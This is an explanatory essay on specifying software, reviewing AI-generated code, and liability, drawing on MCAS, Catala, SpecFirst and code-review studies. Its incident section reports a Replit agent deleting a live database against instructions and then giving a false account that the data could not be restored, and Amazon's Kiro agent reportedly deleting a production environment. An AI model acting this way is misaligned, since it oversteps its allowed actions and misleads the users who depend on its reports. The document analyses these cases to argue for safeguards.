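Indonesia's transport safety committee published its final report on the first crash in 2019. It found that MCAS relied on a single angle sensor, and that the one on this aircraft was a replacement miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and correct it quickly. The committee concluded that this assumption was incorrect, although it followed industry guidelines. Because of this assumption, Boeing had considered one sensor acceptable, and the design met all the certification requirements. The committee also criticised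 maintenance, the crew's performance and the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals and training.

The US National Transportation Safety Board explained in 2019 why Boeing's simulator tests had not exposed the bad assumption. The tests included an unwanted MCAS activation but not the sensor failure that might cause one. A failed sensor also sets off other warnings, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings, so the pilots in the simulator faced a much easier problem than the crews who died.

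Boeing had also changed the requirement. At first, MCAS acted only when both the angle was steep and the acceleration was high, and it could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended it to low speeds, it dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now trigger a much stronger movement. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents.

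These findings don't depend on how the code was written, because a perfect generator given the same specification would have produced the same behaviour. The redesign that the US regulator approved in 2020 changed the specification. MCAS now compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much, acts only once each time the angle is high, and can't push harder than the pilots can pull. The aircraft's safety therefore depends much less on pilots reacting as Boeing had assumed.

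### Balzer's helpful listener

When people talk, many omissions are harmless because the listener can work out what the speaker meant. In *Imprecise Program Specification* (1975), Balzer wanted a generator to do the same. He called information imprecise if no single statement contains it but the statements and their context together imply it.

His example was a short English description of a real system that sends incoming messages to the right offices. He found six kinds of omission:

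| What is missing | Example from the message system | How context fills it |
|---|---|---|
| What an action applies to | Assign the offices listed in a key unless they are "already assigned", without saying to what | "To the key" would make the test pointless, so it must be "to the message" |
| The order of steps | No statement puts the search for keys before the assignment | The assignment uses the keys, so the search comes first |
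| Time | Each message "is assigned" to one office, which could describe a fact or give an order | Check whether it has happened and, if not, do it |
| Detail that doesn't matter | Replace line feeds with "spaces", without saying how many | Any number will do |
| The meaning of a name | Messages are "processed" before assignment | Only editing and searching have to come before it, so "process" means those two |
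| A relation between things | "Top-secret messages" | Messages must have a classification, and top secret is one of its values |

The system guessed two spaces for each line feed. This was harmless because a later rule removed redundant spaces.

When a sentence had two possible meanings, the system could wait for more information or ask the user. Balzer had designed but not built a third option, in which the system would assume one meaning and go back if it failed. Most of the rest of the system was also unfinished. People translated the English into a structured form by hand, and the part that would assemble the program was largely missing.

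One mistake in the example shows the limits of guessing. In the description, the number of copies sent to an office "is a function of" whether the office has to act on the message or only be informed. The system treated this as the only factor, but the description's writers meant that others counted too. The program would run normally but send the wrong number of copies, and someone would have to watch it work to notice. Balzer therefore expected testing to remain necessary even if the final code generation were always correct. He suggested that the generator produce test cases for the points where its interpretation was uncertain.

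Language models now fill gaps like the six in the table without hand-written rules, which is a large part of their appeal. But Balzer's method assumes that people omit something only if it doesn't matter or if a single reading is obvious to them. That assumption fails for many of the errors Lutz studied, because nobody had thought of the requirement, and context can't supply a fact that nobody on the project has written down.

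### Parnas on missile-defence software

In 1985 the United States was planning a system to shoot down nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that nobody could know enough to specify its software:

- The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the enemy would choose what both looked like and could change them on the day.
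- An attack could destroy any of the sensors, weapons and communication links, so engineers could not predict which would be left, or even the heaviest load on the computers.
- Nobody could test the system in realistic conditions, and the war would be too short for anyone to correct the program.

Parnas concluded that "we do not have the information to write specifications that we can trust", and that automatic programming does not help with this. Proof would not help either, since nobody could prove that the specification described what the country needed. Parnas had himself led a US Navy project that wrote a complete requirements document for aircraft software. He reported that such documents are possible, but that the decisions in them are hard to make until people can play with the system, unless they have built a similar one before.

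The best reply came from the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the programme on computing. In December 1985 it blamed designs that required tight central coordination. If each group of weapons could work largely alone, engineers could test the groups separately, and the failure of one would not disable the others. The software would then be simpler, which answers much of Parnas's point about size. The proposal deals less well with unknown decoys, because many well-tested groups could all be fooled in the same way. The makers of later missile defences have had an easier problem, because they could test their systems against known types of rocket and revise the software between attacks.

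One of Parnas's other arguments is now out of date. All the program proofs he had seen covered well under 500 lines, but agents have since helped to verify the xv6 kernel, which is more than ten times as long. However, the ability to verify longer programs does not supply the missing facts about an enemy's decoys.

### Brooks's essential and accidental difficulty

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, generalised the point in *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulty of software into two parts. Essential difficulty comes from working out the concepts: what data the system holds, how they relate, and what the system should do in every case. Accidental difficulty comes from expressing those concepts in a form the computer can run, for example in an awkward language or on a slow machine. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive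 Systems* quotes Brooks as writing that the hardest part of building software is "deciding precisely what to build".

From this he derived a limit. If accidental work makes up a share *a* of the effort, removing all of it speeds up the project by a factor of:

    1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold gain would need *a* to be at least 90%. Prywes had put writing and debugging modules at 25% of a project's cost, so a generator that did this work at no cost would raise productivity by only a third. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He acknowledged that generators already worked well for a few problems, such as sorting and solving differential equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and people have recorded good methods and rules for choosing among them.

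David Harel answered both Brooks and Parnas in *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992). He thought they underestimated what many improvements could achieve together over a longer period. He put particular hope in models that people can run and analyse before building the system. These models help with the essential part because users can see what they have asked for. SCADE and Simulink support his case, at least for control software.

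Language models are a stronger objection because they also do some of the essential work. They can suggest rules for handling refunds, point out that a booking system needs cancellations, and build a prototype in minutes for people to try. Parnas said people need this sort of help to make decisions about requirements. But nearly all the work in a translation such as Bun's is accidental in Brooks's sense. For a new kind of system, agents can remove a smaller share of the work, and nobody has measured that share well.

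### Tax and benefit rules in Catala

The law is the requirement for a program that calculates taxes or benefits. People have argued over its wording at length, and a mistake changes what somebody pays or receives. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed a programming language for such programs, described in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021).

Laws usually state a general rule and then exceptions, sometimes many articles later. In the United States, for example, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their taxable income. For a married couple filing jointly the limit is $500,000 if they meet certain conditions. In Catala's style, with simplified notation, this becomes:

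    limit = 250,000
    exception, if filing jointly and the conditions are met:
        limit = 500,000

The language combines a general rule and its exceptions in a fixed way. If one exception applies, the program uses it. If none applies, it uses the general rule. If two exceptions of equal rank apply, it stops and reports a conflict. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would write a chain of "if" and "otherwise", and the program would follow the first condition that was true, so the order of the lines would settle a legal question, perhaps without the programmer noticing.

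To turn a law into a program, a lawyer and a programmer can write the code together. They copy the text of the law into the file and go through it article by article. The lawyer explains each article, and the programmer writes the code for it directly below. Because the code follows the order of the law, the lawyer can check it later, and an amendment to one article usually affects only the code beneath it. Merigoux and colleagues tried this on the French family benefit and found a bug in the official implementation. That is a good result for a small team with a new tool, though one bug doesn't show how common such errors are.

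Dates can make a rule ambiguous in a less obvious way. A program that has to calculate "one month after 31 March" must round to 30 April or 1 May, because there is no 31 April. If it rounds down, adding one month twice gives 30 May, while adding two months at once gives 31 May. Someone's entitlement could therefore start a day earlier or later depending on how a programmer arranged the calculation. Raphaël Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux studied this problem in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024). They built an analyser that warns when rounding could change a result, and applied it to Catala code for the French housing benefit.

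Officials learn from the warning that a decision is needed, but a lawyer, a ministry or a court has to make it. Catala also can't determine whether a house is someone's "main home", so a person has to judge the facts, and the program takes the answer as an input.

### Models that ask questions

ClarifyGPT (2023), by Fangwen Mu and colleagues, applies a similar idea to requests in English. It has a language model write several programs for the same request and runs them on the same inputs. If the results differ, the request is probably ambiguous. The model then compares the programs, asks the user about the difference and uses the answer to write the final program. For the HumanEval problem about odd numbers in even positions, the model could ask whether positions start at 0 or 1.

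When people answered the questions, GPT-4 solved 80.8% of short Python problems at the first attempt, up from 71.0%. The method can't detect a gap in the requirements if the model always fills it in the same way. For example, if every version of the tank's program used 8 bar, the results would match and the model would generate no questions.

Without a procedure like this, models of that period usually guessed. For *HumanEvalComm* (2024), Jie Wu and Fatemeh Fard made HumanEval's descriptions ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. In more than 60% of cases, the models wrote code instead of asking a question. Newer models may do better, but these tests are also easier than real projects in that each problem has a settled answer the user can supply. If a model had asked the Boeing engineers how quickly pilots would react, they would have answered with their incorrect assumption.

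### SpecFirst

Another approach is to have an agent establish the required behaviour before coding starts. Chen, Chang and colleagues tested this in *SpecFirst* (July 2026) on ProgramBench, a set of 200 command-line programs. For each task, the agent receives the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must write a new program that behaves the same way, and hidden tests check whether it does.

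SpecFirst divides the work between two agents. The first agent runs the original program with empty inputs, deliberate errors and unusual combinations of options, and compares the outputs from similar inputs. It records what it learns in a specification file with six headings, such as error patterns and edge cases. The second agent receives this file and writes the code. In the ordinary method, a single agent explores and codes as it sees fit.

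| Model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, SpecFirst | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | $2.54 → $5.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | $0.35 → $0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | $2.56 → $3.79 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | $2.03 → $3.17 |

The paper's main gains of 6.9–21.3% are relative to the original scores and amount to 2.7–7.2 percentage points. They are consistent, though, and the improvement was larger among nearly complete programs. With GPT-5.5, the share of programs that passed at least 90% of their tests rose from 5.5% to 16.5%.

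When the single GPT-5.5 agent rebuilt a tool called gomplate, it listed all of the tool's function groups early on but never returned to six of them. Its program lacked those six groups and failed 126 tests as a result. A written specification helps by keeping such a list in front of the agent that writes the code.

SpecFirst also costs 48–130% more, so some of the gain could come from the extra work rather than from the file. Chen and colleagues reply that the single agents always stopped on their own, long before their limit of 1,000 turns. This shows that a higher limit would not have helped, but it doesn't show that the file was necessary. A fairer comparison would have been an agent told to keep exploring until it had spent as much as SpecFirst.

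The researchers also examined 50 of SpecFirst's failed tests. In 52% of them the specification was right and the code did not follow it. In another 40% the specification was at fault because it omitted the behaviour (10%), described it wrongly (4%) or was too vague (26%). For instance, a file might specify an error for invalid input but not the exit code, so the second agent had to guess. The remaining 8% depended on the test environment.

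All of this requires a working program to test. ProgramBench treats whatever the original program does as correct, including its faults. An engineer replacing an old controller for the tank could use the same method to find out what it does, but the new controller would then also open the valve at 8 bar, even when the liquid is hot and the limit should be 7. The engineer would have to learn about the lower limit from people who know the tank, provided they are aware of it.

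## Human review, incidents and legal responsibility

On most shared software projects, a colleague has to approve a change before merging it into the main version. The author submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add and remove, and the colleague reads it. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but a person still needs time to read it.

### What a reviewer has to establish

Suppose an agent submits a pull request that adds a second pressure sensor to the tank's controller, and all the tests pass. The reviewer still has to answer several questions:

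- Is this what the plant needs? The valve could respond to the higher reading or to the average, and the average may not be safe.
- Does the code work for inputs that the tests leave out, such as a broken sensor that always reads 0?
- Has the agent removed anything important, such as the rule that sets the smoothed value after a restart?
- Could an attacker misuse the change?
- Will somebody on the team be able to explain and repair the code if it fails at night?

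A reviewer can ask a colleague why they wrote a line of code, but if an agent wrote it, the agent's explanation may not be the real reason. If the person who prompted the agent hasn't read the code, the reviewer is the first person to think about it.

A reviewer who receives four pull requests a day and spends half an hour on each needs two hours. If the number doubles, they need four hours, or half the working day. If they don't have that much time, they have to read faster, leave some of the reading to a machine, or approve changes they haven't read.

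### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set engineers a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The researchers compared each developer's monthly output with the same person's output before using AI, because the early users were already much more productive than other developers before they started. They then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 26 while those colleagues went from 20 to 22, only four of the developer's six extra pull requests would count as an effect of AI.

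The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He et al.'s main estimate of the effect of AI alone is smaller, at 1.46 times, and most of that effect built up over months of use. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not raise their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. Review changed as a result:

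| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything.

The number of reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose per developer but more slowly than the number of pull requests. The share of pull requests that were reverts stayed flat or fell slightly, which is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were now examining less of the code. A missing permission check, like the one that let anyone change the tank's pressure limit, could stay in a program for years without causing a revert. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects,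 incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

This was a favourable setting, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may gain less. The strain on review is probably more widespread. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors with no ownership of the code, and these were approved faster than those from core members. Ideally they would take longer to approve, because people who don't know a project are more likely to miss what a change might break.

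### Do people trust generated code too much?

A reviewer may approve code quickly because they trust it or because they have no time. In an experiment, researchers can give all participants the same task and observe what they accept.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions. They accepted wrong suggestions more often when the code was complex, which is a problem if agents submit larger changes.

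Tang and colleagues did find an effect in another experiment, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Participants who were told that a short piece of code was machine-generated searched for more information and checked more, but their mental workload also rose. The two results are compatible, because people can check more without making better decisions.

People are also overconfident about code they helped to write. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), participants did two security tasks, with or without an AI assistant. Nobody produced a fully secure solution, but most were confident that they had. Only three people without AI and one with it recognised that their code was insecure on one task, and five without and two with it did on the other. AI may have made the overconfidence a little worse, but the numbers are too small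 to tell, and people working without it were badly overconfident too.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 159 developers recruited through a freelancing site built a small web application with a login, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Code security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but more experienced programmers wrote more secure code. Participants did not trust the paid version more than the free one. With about 53 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect of AI in either direction.

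These experiments gave people small tasks. None tested a reviewer with thirty pull requests waiting, which is the situation that should worry companies most.

Some remedies have experimental support. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises experiments with AI decision aids in which explanations made people rely on the AI more, whether or not it was right. Making people work on the problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, though it took more effort. Before reading a pull request, a reviewer could write down what the controller should do if a sensor is broken. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an experiment in which security prompts and guidelines reduced developers' use of insecure AI-generated code.

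### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs code. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the application's live database of executive contacts, even though Lemkin had told it to make no further changes.

The agent then generated a false message to Lemkin that Replit could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it himself, and LatestLY quotes a post in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". An interview article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* gives a milder account, in which Replit recovered the data and the event was not a catastrophic failure.

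A language model can generate a plausible answer about backups without checking whether any exist, so the false statement alone is not evidence of an intention to deceive, although some headlines called it a lie. Either way, a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

The agent could do this much damage because it had access to the live database during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

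### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025 a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs stopped working in one region. According to The Standard, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times's sources also described a second outage linked to an AI tool. The Stack reports that a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

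Amazon blames user error, saying that a misconfigured role gave too much access and that the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It also says that no customer contacted it about the interruption, and it calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud service "entirely false". The Decoder reports a slightly narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service. Both accounts could be true if the incident was internal.

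Both explanations of the December outage can be true, since the access settings allowed the deletion and, according to the newspaper, the agent chose it. An engineer with the same access might have made the same mistake, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a working environment to fix a problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which is sensible under either explanation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool, so engineers were also under pressure to use it.

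### A script that flagged veterans' contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the US Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a script to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He had no experience in health care or government. He used AI to help write the code and finished the first version on his second day.

The script sent the beginning of each contract, about 2,500 words, to an older OpenAI model. It prompted the model to give details such as the contract's value and then to determine whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. ProPublica, which obtained the code, reports that the script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

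Many of the judgments were also poor. The prompt instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" but badly explained what supports that care, so the model flagged internet services for VA offices. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that the model had extracted no information from that contract.

Without records of each decision, nobody outside the department can tell how many cancellations the script caused. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The VA says its staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and Lavingia says they corrected the values that were wrong. He also said he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. But employees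 told ProPublica that before he arrived they had sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited the justification to 255 characters. An oversight group quoted by ProPublica doubted that the VA had done the necessary checks.

### Faulty code and harmful actions

None of these cases is clearly an example of bad AI-written code, though people often cite them as such. The Replit agent ran a command that deleted data, and so did Kiro if the newspaper's account is right. At the VA, AI helped to write the script, but the documented errors came from vague instructions, missing text and a weak model's answers. A script with no coding errors would have made the same mistakes with the same prompts and model.

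The generated code in the Bun port contained a leftover placeholder value. It did no harm until a project had too many long file names, so a reviewer or a test had time to catch it. When an agent deletes a database, the damage is immediate, and even careful review of its pull requests would not prevent it because the deletion isn't in one. The owner has to limit what the agent can do, require approval for dangerous commands, and keep backups.

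Faulty generated code may cause more incidents than public reports suggest, since outage reports seldom identify who or what wrote the line at fault. Jost and colleagues mention one exception, an outage after which Amazon asked senior engineers to deal with problems from "Gen-AI-assisted" changes.

### Thompson's dishonest compiler

Source code review has a limit that spending more time on it cannot remove, as Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

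A compiler is a program, and its makers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Suppose someone alters a compiler so that it secretly adds a weakness whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, and adds the whole alteration whenever it compiles a compiler. They can then remove every trace of the alteration from the source code. A reviewer will find nothing wrong with the source of either program, but each new version of the compiler will still contain the alteration because the old version adds it.

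A second compiler, written independently, provides a check. David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, worked the method out in detail in the 2000s and called it diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler.
2. Use the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with what the suspect compiler produces from that source code.

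The compiler from step 1 will contain different machine instructions from the suspect one because a second compiler generated it. But if the suspect compiler has no hidden alteration, both implement the same source code and should produce identical output. A difference may have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the file, but someone has to explain it. Identical output shows that the suspect compiler matches its source code, so reviewing the source is worthwhile again. The method fails if the suspect and second compilers contain the same hidden alteration, which is unlikely if unrelated groups wrote them.

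### When a model writes the tests or builds its successor

Using a second language model to check the first is a weaker safeguard than checking one compiler against another. Two correct compilers must agree on what a program does, but two models can give different answers to an English request without either being wrong. The models can also miss the same errors because they learned from similar text.

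*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small trials in which models reviewed Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule, every time. When finding the bug required knowledge of the particular business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even with four models from three families. Its results favour written test scenarios over AI review, but the scenarios targeted the exact bugs, so the study is a poor test of how the two compare in ordinary work.

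If one model writes both the code and the tests, they can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose a plant's operators want an alarm after two high readings within a minute, but the model writes code that requires two high readings in a row. If its tests make the same assumption, the code will pass. The tests can still catch slips in the code, but they can't show that the model interpreted the request correctly. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) reports a similar worry among practitioners that errors would go undetected if AI both wrote and reviewed code.

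Faults in generated code are more serious when a model writes the code for training or testing its successor. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that these faults can end up in the new model, where they are expensive to remove and may be impossible to detect. For instance, a testing script might accidentally discard the runs in which the new model behaves dangerously. The company would then think the new model safer than it is and might let it write the next testing script.

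As with Thompson's compiler, a fault can outlast the code that caused it, but here nobody has to plant it deliberately. Wheeler's check has no equivalent here, because nobody can read a model's weights as source code, and a second company can't retrain the model independently and expect identical weights. Developers can still have people or unrelated tools write the most important tests, and keep those tests out of the new model's reach.

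Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing the people as well. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and question those responsible, who would have to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could. If a quarter of all work would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷ ≈ 0.99). If 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and it takes 90 to reach 99%.

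The idea is promising but untested. Someone who understands a program well can still miss a fault in it, so this kind of audit can't replace tests.

### Liability in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software. The new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

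An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If a brewery's tank bursts because of a fault in a controller programmed by an agent, an injured worker could claim against the controller's maker, just as if a person had written the code.

The maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The maker could not rely on this defence just because its own staff hadn't read the code. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, they must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can try to rebut that presumption.

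The worker would probably have no claim under the directive against the language model's supplier, because the model was used to make the controller but isn't a component of it. Courts have not yet ruled on this. The maker could try to recover its costs from the supplier, but the contract between them may limit what the supplier owes.

The directive covers injury and damage to private property and private data. It would not compensate the brewery for its lost beer, or a business for a deleted customer database like Lemkin's. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

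The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks, though medical devices, cars and certified aviation products have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If an attacker used the tank's settings page to raise the pressure limit, the maker would have to report it on this schedule.

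In December 2026, the Act already requires a company to report an exploited vulnerability in generated code, but its main duties do not apply until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to assess security risks, design products to reduce them, check components from other suppliers and provide security updates.

### Liability in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on liability for software, so injured people usually sue under state law. They can claim that the company was negligent, meaning that it did not take reasonable care, or that a defective product hurt them. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design. The parties later settled before a final ruling.

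If generated code causes only financial loss, the injured company usually has to rely on its contract, but software licences often exclude most liability. A supplier whose government contract ends because of a bad script may also have limited recourse, because US government contracts normally let an agency end them for its own convenience if it pays certain costs.

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that someone else was also at fault.

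Some industries have stricter rules that hold the regulated company responsible for its software, whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Since 2023, makers of connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components when they seek approval. A bank that makes an error in a consumer's electronic payment generally has to investigate within ten business days of hearing about it, or credit the money provisionally if it needs longer. Aircraft software has to pass the certification process already described.

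### Which safeguards have evidence

The strongest case is for limiting an agent's permissions. Nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled trial, but the incidents show clearly how it works. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however badly it misreads an instruction. For the tank, the agent could edit a copy of the controller's code and run it in a simulator, but only an engineer could install it at the plant. Replit and Amazon both tightened access after their incidents. Backups deserve almost as much attention, since Lemkin's loss was only an inconvenience because a working backup existed.

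Independent tests have the strongest experimental support. Hidden tests exposed faults that GenProg's own tests had missed, and an unrelated program exposed the swapped data in Philipp's verified SSH software. These tests are independent because someone other than the code's author decides what the right result is.

Staged release means giving a new version to a few users first and stopping if something goes wrong. This works in principle for common faults, but none of the studies above measured how well it works for generated code. A trial with 1,000 users will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one user in 100, but the chance is under 10% for a fault that affects one in 10,000. A trial may also miss a security hole that no attacker has looked for yet. For the relief valve, the first stage should be a single tank with a spring-operated valve as a backup.

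Records of origin show which code an AI wrote, from what prompt, and who approved it. The evidence that they help reviewers is mixed. Tang's experiment suggests that reviewers check more when they are told the code's origin, but the larger experiment found no effect on their decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes there is little evidence on how reviewers turn concerns about AI code into decisions. The records are still worth keeping for investigations and lawsuits, provided merging the code doesn't erase them. They might have settled how many VA contracts the script helped to cancel.

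A named owner is a person who answers for a piece of software after its release. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. This supports naming an owner, but the experiment did not involve code, and the effect depends on the owner having time to check. An engineer who has to approve forty pull requests a day is accountable for all of them but can't read most of them properly. A company that names an owner for the tank's controller should also limit how many changes that person must approve, and let them refuse any change they don't understand.
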